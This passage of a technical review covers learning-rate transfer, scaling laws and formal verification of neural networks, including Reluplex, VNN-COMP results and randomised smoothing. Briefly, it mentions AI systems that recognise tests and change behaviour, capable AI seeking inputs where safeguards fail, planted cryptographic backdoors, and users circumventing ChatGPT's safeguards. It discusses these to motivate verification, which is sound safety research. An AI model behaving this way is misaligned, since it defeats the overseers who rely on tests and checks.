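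*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that learning rates transfer across widths, but only for networks without activation functions. The best rate tends to a nonzero constant as the width goes to infinity. For the first gradient step on one standardised example, the constant is 1/L, where L is the number of trained layers. The gap between the best rate at width n and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

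It is less clear why transfer works in real language models. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that the derivation of μP assumes few training steps relative to the width, a fixed dataset, and updates that align perfectly with the activations. Ordinary training violates all three assumptions. μP differs from standard practice in four ways, and Kalra and Barkeshli tested all sixteen combinations. Almost all of the benefit came from giving the embedding layer a higher learning rate.

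Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, instead emphasise weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In their language models, the assumed alignment held only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay kept the internal representations changing at the same relative rate in narrow and wide networks. They conclude that μP mainly acts as an implicit warm-up, a period of smaller updates at the start of training, and found that stronger explicit warm-up schedules could largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research in which μP helps mainly early in training and needs adjustments to weight decay.

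The recipe nevertheless keeps working in settings far from those it was derived for. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) used it with Muon, a newer optimiser, on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. The best learning rate carried over to models eight times wider, which it did not do under the standard rules. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that the best rate drifts more with Muon than with Adam. In its language-model test, the drift raised the loss only slightly, because the loss was nearly flat around the best rate.

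### Scaling laws

Engineers noticed that loss falls predictably with scale long before anyone could derive it. For models of one family, the loss follows a power law such as

L(D) = L∞ + A / D^α

where D is the amount of data, L∞ is the loss that no amount of data can remove, and A and α are constants that people fit to measurements. Similar laws hold for model size and computation. If α is 1/3, eight times as much data halves the removable part of the loss. If α is 0.1, halving it takes about a thousand times as much. Companies use such curves to decide how large a model to train.

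In their survey of the field, Simon and colleagues wrote that no theory could robustly predict these exponents across realistic settings, but they cite *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) as progress. The paper calculates α for data from two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. Roughly, more data makes fainter and more distant correlations detectable, and the second measurement gives how much that longer context improves prediction. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched the curves of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and on Wikipedia text.

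*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) also starts from the data, but uses a much simpler model that predicts each token from the one before. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, a power law in which a few words are very common and most are rare. Enoch and Dohmatob assume such frequencies and fixed random embeddings, and derive how the excess loss depends on width and vocabulary size. The predicted curves closely match experiments on real text.

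Other researchers think the data matter much less. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) studies how the nonlinearity of attention produces an exponent of 1/3, even when the data contain no power law, as the network learns to put nearly all its attention weight on a few positions. In the language models it examined, the loss fell as a power law with an exponent close to 1/3, and scores in some attention heads grew in size as a power law with a similar exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) generalises this into the hypothesis that architecture and data change the coefficient A but not the exponent.

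These views conflict. Simon and colleagues remark that measured exponents do not look like simple fractions, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that they seem to depend more on the data than on the architecture. It also notes that the rigorous theory does not yet cover transformers. Training one architecture on texts with very different correlations could test the dispute. The formula from Cagnetta and colleagues implies that the exponent should change, whereas the universality hypothesis implies that only the coefficient should. A difference might be hard to see, though, since *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the power-law form may be an artefact of fitting curves with too few free constants.

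### The edge of stability

Another regularity concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 19, the factor is −0.9, so the weight overshoots the minimum at each step but still converges. With h = 21, the factor is −1.1 and the oscillation grows. The boundary between the two cases is h = 2/η, which is 20 here.

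When researchers trained three architectures on small photographs, using the whole dataset for every step, the sharpness rose to the boundary of 2/η and then hovered at or just above it. Training did not break down, and the loss kept falling over the longer run.

The two-weight model with loss (ab − 1)² shows why growing oscillations need not make training fail. At a minimum its sharpness is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1), 8.5 at (2, 0.5) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). With η = 0.1, training can settle at the first two points but not the third. Very small steps keep a² − b² constant, but a step of ordinary size multiplies it by 1 − 4η²(ab − 1)². Moderate oscillations therefore bring a and b closer in size and move the weights towards flatter minima. Simon and colleagues describe a general version of this self-stabilisation. They also describe later work that closely predicts the path of the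 weights by adding a curvature penalty to smooth gradient descent.

That account is quantitative and covers realistic networks, but mainly when each training step uses the whole dataset. Practical training uses random batches, which the account does not yet fully cover. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises, except in networks without activation functions.

### Similar behaviour in different networks

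Coarse assumptions are sometimes enough to predict a network's individual outputs, not only its average behaviour. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and Simon and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with different architectures produced nearly identical images from the same noise. Theories based on only a few general biases, such as a preference for local structure, predict some of this behaviour accurately. Networks trained on different tasks also seem to develop similar internal representations, although recent work shows that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how it is measured.

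Findings like these are some evidence for what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. If true, it would justify taking most of the limits in this section. Simon and colleagues admit that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it, and say that finding a benefit only finite size could provide would refute it.

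### The case against

Simon and colleagues also respond to the objection that competent people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that successful deep learning is recent, that the field is now much larger, and that most sciences took decades to mature. This is a fair reason not to read much into past failure, but it gives no positive reason to expect success. *Quick Paper Review*, an assessment on the forum LessWrong, finds that the research has mostly explained phenomena people already knew about. In the discussion below it, the reviewer adds that deep learning theory also had plenty of sophisticated mathematics in 2016, which turned out to be even less relevant. The exponents from Cagnetta and colleagues are a better answer than the appeal to history because theorists previously could not calculate them, though so far they cover only two modest datasets.

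Another objection is that theorists only understand systems much simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory will take considerable time, but argue that "local theories" of parts of the system are already useful. μP is their best example. The reviewer doubts that it shows this, because people can find such rules by experiment or with simple toy models, and the engineers the reviewer spoke to had not found academic theory useful for language models. But Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models that used variants of μP, and cite evidence that some commercial ones did something similar. A derivation from a toy model is also the kind of theory Simon and colleagues are defending. Their reply therefore succeeds in showing that local theories are useful, but it is weaker as evidence of understanding, because the assumptions behind μP quickly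 fail in practice.

Some critics would rather have a theory of data than a theory of the learner, but Simon and colleagues say both are necessary. A commenter on the review suggests that theorists have had trouble with the largest models because the important complexity lies in the data. The reviewer answers that the learner matters too, since a rock cannot generalise from any dataset. Scaling-law research supports both sides, because one group derives exponents from text and another derives them from attention.

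Simon and colleagues also consider whether AI will understand itself before people do. They expect human experts to stay involved, but this is more a forecast than an argument. Their stronger point, about safety, is that people who oversee AI systems will want a theory they can follow, whoever discovers it.

The hardest objection is that a theory of weights and gradients cannot describe a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and goals to psychology. They hope learning mechanics will support the other two fields, for instance by showing when interpretability researchers can safely assume that a network represents concepts as directions in its activations. They defend the research well, but in doing so they concede the objection. The reviewer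 points out that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms in any particular network, let alone of auditing one.

Most of the results above support that judgement. They describe a typical training run, and often an average over random starting weights, whereas an auditor has one finished network and wants to know what it will do. Other approaches start from the finished network. Methods such as cumulant propagation estimate its average output from its weights, and researchers have also tried to prove that a given network has a stated property.

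## Can a property of a network be proved exactly for all inputs?

To prove something about a trained network, we first have to state it precisely. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, define a verification problem by a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of outputs, usually unwanted ones. The problem is to find out whether any allowed input produces one of those outputs. If a verifier (a program that solves such problems) finds such an input, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network on it. If there is none, the property holds for every allowed input, even if there are infinitely many. An exact method can always determine which is the case, given enough time.

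Take the XOR network again, but let each input range from −1 to 1, and ask whether the output can exceed 1. The sum of the inputs, s, now runs from −2 to 2, so each hidden unit can be on or off. That gives four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Range of s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −2 to 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 1 | s |
| on | on | 1 to 2 | 2 − s |
| off | on | impossible | none |

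Within each case, the output is a linear function of the inputs, so its highest value is easy to find. The highest value across all cases is 1, which proves the property. If the property were instead that the output never exceeds 0.9, some inputs in the second case, such as (0.5, 0.45), would be counterexamples.

The same method works for any ReLU network. Linear programming, which optimises linear functions under linear constraints, solves each case quickly, though there can be too many cases to check. Units that stay on or stay off for all allowed inputs need no splitting, but k undecided units can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, which is about a million for 20 units and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

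### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these cases by extending the simplex method, which solves a set of linear constraints by starting from a guess and repairing one violated constraint at a time. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables, allows them to violate the ReLU relation temporarily, and repairs these violations along with those of the linear constraints. Earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

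One example in the paper is a network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The algorithm checks whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Every value starts at 0, so y is too small, and the algorithm raises it to 0.5. To keep y equal to the sum of the two units' outputs, it also raises the first unit's output to 0.5. A ReLU with an input of 0 cannot output 0.5, so the algorithm raises that unit's input to 0.5, and x with it. The second unit's input must then be −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and the algorithm found it without splitting into cases.

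Reluplex splits a unit into its on and off cases only after several attempts to repair it have failed (five in the experiments). After each split, it narrows the possible ranges of other units, which often settles whether they are on or off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units left none undecided.

They tested the method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks replaced a lookup table of more than two gigabytes with less than three megabytes of weights. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five numbers that describe the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Engineers had previously certified such systems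 partly by simulating 1.5 million encounters, but simulations cannot cover every input in a continuous range.

For 42 of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved that the output is never "clear of conflict" in specified encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. Checking a property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours of computation. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Reluplex also found an input on which one network's output differed from the lookup table's, confirming a fault that had appeared in simulations.

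### Why some networks are hard to check

The verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all be true at once. Katz and colleagues turn any such list into a network. They write true as 1 and false as 0, so "not C" becomes 1 − C. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three parts of a condition, then

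1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 when at least one part is true and 0 when none is. The network adds up these results for all n conditions, and its output reaches n only if every condition holds. A fast verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

The construction must also force each input to be exactly 0 or 1, because a network's inputs can lie between those values. Otherwise, setting every input to 0.5 would satisfy every condition, since three halves add up to more than 1. The extra units that Katz and colleagues describe do not exclude 0.5, but the verification problem can exclude it by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero for each input x. For inputs from 0 to 1, this expression is zero only at 0 and 1.

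A single input can disprove a property, but Elboher and colleagues point out that a complete proof that it holds may grow exponentially in size with the number of units.

### Branch-and-bound and its current reach

Most leading verifiers now use branch-and-bound. They first calculate a sound bound on the output over the whole input set, usually by replacing each ReLU with linear upper and lower bounds. If the bound excludes the unwanted outputs, the proof is finished. Otherwise they split the problem and calculate a tighter bound for each part. A split either divides the range of an input or treats an undecided unit's on and off states as separate cases. Verifiers drop the parts they have proved and keep splitting the others, and they usually also search for counterexamples.

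For the XOR network on the unit square, the bound calculated earlier allowed outputs up to 2. This proves that the output never exceeds 3, but not that it never exceeds 1. The limit of 1 can be proved by splitting into two cases, one with the second unit on and one with it off. The number of splits needed therefore depends on both the network and how far the limit to be proved is above the network's true maximum output.

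Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 verifiers did on 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months using an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. Three verifiers solved all 186 aircraft problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, although some of these originally took days or never finished.

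| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Settled by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Road-image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |

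The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove a property of it. Some of the image generators are far larger than some of the image classifiers, but only five of their inputs vary, each within a small range. For these classifiers, the property is that a tiny change to any or all of the pixels never changes the label, and the researchers who proposed the problems had removed the easiest images. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. Its problems allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

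Networks can be trained to be easier to verify, but this reduces their accuracy. One such classifier labelled 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stayed correct for 66% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range. For another, trained for changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Across 60,000 problems on six networks of this kind, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 5% overall, and on 14% for the worst network.

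Transformers are harder to verify than simple networks because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. Some of the road-image generators include transformers, but only five of their inputs vary. Another set of problems in the competition uses two transformers that classify small images and have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to analyse. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but it calculates sound bounds on attention in the first two layers, near particular inputs, rather than proving exact results about the text the model produces.

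The sentence classifiers in the table show how much a proof about language can leave out. They are meant to recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A much larger language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small classifier takes that list as its input. To set up a problem, researchers generate variations of one sentence and find the smallest box that contains the lists for all of them. A proof covers every point in the box, but another paraphrase may fall outside it, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the lists.

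Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main track, one highly ranked tool returned 94 incorrect results and the winner returned one. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round at every step, so an output very close to the limit may cross it when the network runs. Elboher and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. They propose shortening these proofs by merging similar units into a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original.

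### Three barriers that are easy to confuse

Verifying a property of any particular ReLU network is decidable, because splitting into cases always finishes eventually. NP-completeness concerns how long the check may take, and a faster computer or a better algorithm can make it practical to verify more networks, as happened with the aircraft networks. People sometimes say that verifying an AI system is impossible without saying which obstacle they mean.

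Undecidability is more severe, because it means that no algorithm can answer every instance of a question, however long it runs. By Rice's theorem, every question about what a program does is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print "yes". Given any program, we could write a new one that runs it with its output hidden and then prints "yes". The new program would print "yes" only if the original finishes, so the checker could tell us whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

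The theorem needs programs that can run for an unlimited time. A recurrent neural network, which feeds its own state back into itself at every step, can act as such a program if its input has no maximum length and its arithmetic is exact. Bollig includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether it accepts any input at all. But a language model with a maximum text length has finitely many possible inputs, so a verifier could in principle try them all. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that this is impractical because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length, and a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 tokens. An exact check is therefore decidable but infeasible, unless the verifier can use the model's structure or restrict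 the texts to a set with a simple description.

The lack of a specification is a separate problem, since no amount of computing power can prove a property that nobody has defined. Choosing the right property was difficult even for the aircraft networks, which have only five inputs. One of the properties Katz and colleagues tested was that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice. The verifier had worked correctly on a property that was not what people wanted, and a word like "harmless" is far harder to define than that property.

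### Recent claims of impossibility

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan treats an input, the system's output and a policy as one piece of data, x, and proves that for large enough n, no sound formal system can prove the statement "x complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n".

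The proof uses an argument by Gregory Chaitin. If the formal system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search through all its proofs, stop at the first one of the right form, and print the x it mentions. The program's length would be a constant plus roughly the number of digits in n, which for large n is much less than n. The program would then be a short description of x, contradicting the proof that x has none.

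This is correct, but it does not imply Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. The argument rules out only a proof that x is complex, so a proof that x is compliant may still exist. Suppose the policy is that a car must brake whenever its sensors report an obstacle within ten metres. A simple program can check this by reading the reported distance and the car's action, however complicated the rest of the sensor data may be. Hasan's own remedy, attaching a checkable proof of compliance to each output, would be impossible if the conclusion were true.

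*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the broader claim that checking whether an AI system is safe is coNP-complete. This is closely related to the result of Katz and colleagues, since proving that no counterexample exists is the reverse of finding one. Yao adds that the check could take longer than the age of the universe. It could for some systems, but a worst-case theorem cannot show that it would for any particular one. The aircraft problems belong to a class that is just as hard in the worst case, yet each now takes less than two minutes.

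Yao also says that tolerating a few errors does not help. The theorem behind this claim applies only when the tolerated error rate is below the smallest nonzero rate the system could have. If the input is a string of 30 bits and all strings are equally likely, that smallest rate is less than one in a billion, and it halves with each extra bit. Yet Yao cites one in a billion as the standard required of critical systems, and places it in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system.

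The paper's own experiment contradicts another of its claims, that safe networks have measure zero and so a randomly chosen parameter setting has no chance of being safe. Yao sampled 50,000 random policies and found that 0.372% met the safety threshold. Safe settings may be rare, but if they had measure zero, the sample would have contained none. More generally, if a network satisfies a condition by a margin on a bounded set of inputs, so do all networks with sufficiently similar parameters, and these parameter settings fill a region of positive volume. For example, the output of the XOR network on the unit square is at most 1, so if safety means staying below 2, the network remains safe under small changes to any of its nine parameters.

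### Do worst-case results apply to trained networks?

Yao expects the objection that hard cases may be rare in practice, and replies that a capable AI system with bad goals will search for the situations in which safeguards fail. This is a good reason to want guarantees that cover every input. But NP-completeness is a worst-case result about networks. It shows that some networks are hard to check, and a system that searches for dangerous inputs does not make its own weights harder to analyse by doing so.

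The network in the NP-completeness proof has weights chosen to encode a logical puzzle, and there is no theorem that training produces anything similar. Experiments suggest that small trained networks are much easier to verify than the worst case. On the aircraft networks, Reluplex always needed far fewer nested splits than the 300 that could have been required. Networks that encode logical puzzles can also be easy to verify in practice. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved them all.

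Verifying an ordinary network can still become much harder as the set of inputs grows. Katz and colleagues asked whether small changes to the inputs of an aircraft network could change its advice. At one test point, it took six seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 could not alter the advice, and four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. Larger input sets usually leave more units undecided. Another set of problems in the competition came from a program that rewrites a network to make more of its units undecided without changing the function it computes. The difficulty therefore depends on the weights, and two networks that compute the same function may differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

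Success with small networks does not show that large ones will be easy to verify. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up exactness. They never accept a false property, but they may fail to prove a true one. Someone may also deliberately make a network hard to check, for example by planting a cryptographic backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a secret input triggers.

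### The case for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that despite these difficulties, developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide quantitative guarantees. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Test results would also be misleading if a system could recognise a test and change its behaviour, or if the world changed after deployment. The paper compares AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years and better theory later helped to bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

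Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can cover a whole system, including conventional software and hardware around the AI, so it need not involve an exact analysis of a huge network. *Containment Verification* (2026) applies this approach by proving properties of the software that controls which actions a model can take. These properties hold whatever the model outputs, but the proofs cannot cover harm that the software cannot represent.

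Yao argues that no AI system can count as safety-critical in the engineering sense, because engineers certify a bridge or a reactor by listing every way it can fail, whereas people use machine learning precisely when they cannot list all the rules. The aircraft networks are a counterexample to this general claim. People can often check a result without knowing how to produce it, and a single line stating that the system must never report "clear of conflict" in a certain region rules out infinitely many failures without listing them.

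The objection is much stronger for open-ended systems such as chatbots. Specifying that such a system must not cause harm requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general, although proposals exist. When no single specification is adequate, they suggest using several, or a probability distribution over them.

The world model may be an even bigger problem. It has to include every future effect that matters to safety, and a proof based on it cannot show that it is accurate. Checking its accuracy takes observation and experiment, so some of the uncertainty that Dalrymple and colleagues find in testing would remain as uncertainty about the world model. Stating the assumptions explicitly still helps, because other people can examine them and make them more cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept guarantees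 weaker than an exact proof, such as a sound upper bound on the probability of harm.

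## What do sound bounds prove, and what do they give up?

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so branch-and-bound verifiers start with a sound bound, which takes much less computation. A tight enough bound completes the verification without any splitting, but the methods for calculating bounds vary greatly in tightness.

### Abstract interpretation

The idea comes from program analysis, where Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977 as abstract interpretation. Suppose a program reads a whole number i from 0 to 9 and then looks up entry 2i + 1 in a list numbered from 0 to 19. Instead of trying all ten values of i, we can work with ranges. Since 2i lies between 0 and 18, 2i + 1 lies between 1 and 19, so the program never reads past the end of the list. The range from 1 to 19 also contains even numbers, although 2i + 1 is always odd. This doesn't affect the proof that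 the program stays within the list, but it means we can't use the range to prove that the program never reads entry 6.

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for a network. An abstract value is a simple description, such as a range, of a set of numbers. For each operation in the network, an abstract transformer takes an abstract value for the inputs and returns one for the outputs. The transformer is sound if its result includes every output the operation can produce from those inputs, though it may include others. Applying sound transformers layer by layer gives a set that contains every possible output of the network.

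A simple example is a network that passes one input x, between 0 and 1, to two identical units and subtracts one result from the other. Its output, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), is always 0. If we track only the range of each unit, we find that each lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 1. This range is too wide because it leaves out the fact that the two units always have the same value. If we instead write each unit as a linear expression in x, both expressions are x, and the difference is exactly 0.

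*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) describes a probabilistic version of abstract interpretation that gives up the worst-case guarantee in exchange for information about typical behaviour. In one example, a unit adds two whole numbers from −3 to 3 and applies a ReLU. An ordinary analysis that tracks only signs finds that the result is zero or positive. The probabilistic analysis finds that it is zero with probability 4/7 if all inputs are equally likely.

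### Zonotopes and triangles

These ranges, called intervals, take the least computation but are usually the loosest description. A zonotope is more informative: it represents every quantity as a linear expression in shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. For the XOR network on the unit square, the inputs are x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, so their sum is s = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂. The first hidden unit is never off, so its output is s.

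The second hidden unit receives z = s − 1, which runs from −1 to 1, so the unit may be on or off and its output is not a linear expression. However, ReLU(z) is always between z/2 and z/2 + 0.5. A standard analysis called DeepZ therefore represents the output as z/2 + 0.25 + 0.25ε₃, where ε₃ is a new unknown that covers the error. The network's output is then

y = s − 2(z/2 + 0.25 + 0.25ε₃) = 0.5 − 0.5ε₃

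because the terms with ε₁ and ε₂ cancel. This gives a range from 0 to 1, which is exactly right, whereas intervals gave −2 to 2.

Linear relaxation encloses each ReLU more tightly. If a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output h satisfies

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, these three constraints enclose a triangle. For inputs from −1 to 1, the last constraint is h ≤ (z + 1)/2. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the constraints allow anything up to 0.5. Linear programming can find the best bound that satisfies all the triangles' constraints at once. DeepPoly, a faster and widely used method, keeps only one lower and one upper line for each unit. It substitutes these lines from the last layer back to the first, until the bounds on the output depend only on the network's inputs.

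These methods also lose precision once units can switch between on and off. The table gives the range each method computes for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

| Method | x from 0 to 1 | x from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Zonotopes | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Triangles | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| True output | 0 | 0 |

When x can be negative, each unit has its own triangle, so at x = 0 the constraints allow one unit to output 0.5 while an identical unit outputs 0.

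### The convex relaxation barrier

The bounds get looser with depth. Suppose a layer without activation functions turns two numbers a and b into a + b and a − b. Two such layers give 2a and 2b. If a and b start between −1 and 1, the results lie between −2 and 2, but intervals give −4 to 4, which is twice as wide. Every further pair of layers doubles this ratio, so after 20 layers the intervals are about 1,000 times too wide. Zonotopes are exact here because everything is linear. With ReLUs, however, every undecided unit adds error, which widens the ranges in the next layer. Wider ranges leave more units undecided and make their triangles taller. The height at zero is 0.5 for inputs from −1 to 1, and 1 for inputs from −2 to 2.

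*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) put the existing linear relaxation methods into one framework and calculated the best bound that any of them could give. Even this bound was not tight in any of the cases studied.

Bollig's first small network, which computes the larger of its two inputs as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, shows the problem. For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to output 0.5 when the inputs are equal. The bound on the network's output at (1, 1) is therefore 1.5, although the maximum of two such numbers is never more than 1. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, cite a proof that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers.

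But other constraints can tighten the bound. Since x₁ is at most 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) cannot exceed 1 − x₂, and adding this constraint lowers the bound to exactly 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives the full set of such constraints for a single unit, using the known range of each input as well as the range of their weighted sum. The 2019 barrier therefore applies to one way of relaxing a unit, not to every method that handles units one at a time.

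Mao and colleagues prove that a more general limit applies even to methods that treat all the units in a layer together. In their example, a layer has two units that can each output up to 2, but whenever one exceeds 1 the other is 0. The layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). A convex set that contains two points also contains the line segment between them, so every convex relaxation of this layer includes (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from the two outputs, u₁ and u₂. The true minimum of this sum is 1, but the sum is 0 at (1, 1), so such a relaxation cannot prove a lower bound above 0.

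The gap can be arbitrarily large in other networks, and Mao and colleagues extend the result to methods that treat any fixed number of consecutive layers together. They also describe how to overcome this limitation by adding a moderate number of carefully chosen ReLU units that leave the network's function unchanged, or by splitting the input set into smaller pieces, as branch-and-bound does.

The 2019 study notes that this looseness may matter less for networks trained to be easy to verify. Interval bounds are among the loosest, yet networks trained with them had the best verified accuracy at the time.

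### Speed and scale

Precise analyses used to run out of time or memory on large networks. Singh and colleagues' program Scepter reduces the resources needed by working out only once which earlier quantities each bound depends on. These dependencies follow from the architecture, so Scepter can reuse them for different weights and inputs. It recalculates only the numbers, which in exact arithmetic match those from the original analysis. With Scepter, DeepPoly finished on the image classifier VGG-16, which has 13.6 million units. The largest network that any competing DeepPoly program completed had about 968,000 units.

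An analysis of VGG-16 can finish and still produce bounds too loose to prove anything useful about the network. But a faster analysis lets a verifier split the inputs more finely. With a limit of 25 seconds per problem, a splitting procedure that used Scepter proved 68 properties on which the same procedure timed out when it used auto_LiRPA, a leading competitor.

In transformers, bounds can be made tighter by using the fact that attention weights always add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example with three attention weights, bounded by 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to both be 0.5, so they do not prove that the first is the largest. But since the weights add up to 1, and the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second can be at most 0.3. The first is therefore larger than the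 second by at least 0.2.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a given classifier with one that is easier to bound, instead of finding better bounds for the original. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original is most likely to give when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each input value. The method needs no access to the weights, and the formula for the bound does not depend on the network's depth.

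Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an input can move before the smoothed label might change. Suppose the original classifier gives the top label with probability at least p_A under the noise, and any other label with probability at most p_B. The smoothed label then stays the same for every disturbance shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

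where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. The length of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. If we know only p_A, we can set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose the top label has probability 0.9. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the noisy inputs that get this label from all the others. A probability of 0.9 means this boundary is 1.28σ from the input. Moving the input straight towards the boundary lowers the probability, which reaches one half at the boundary. If the boundary has any other shape but gives the same starting probability, the label keeps its majority for at least that distance, so the guaranteed radius is 1.28σ.

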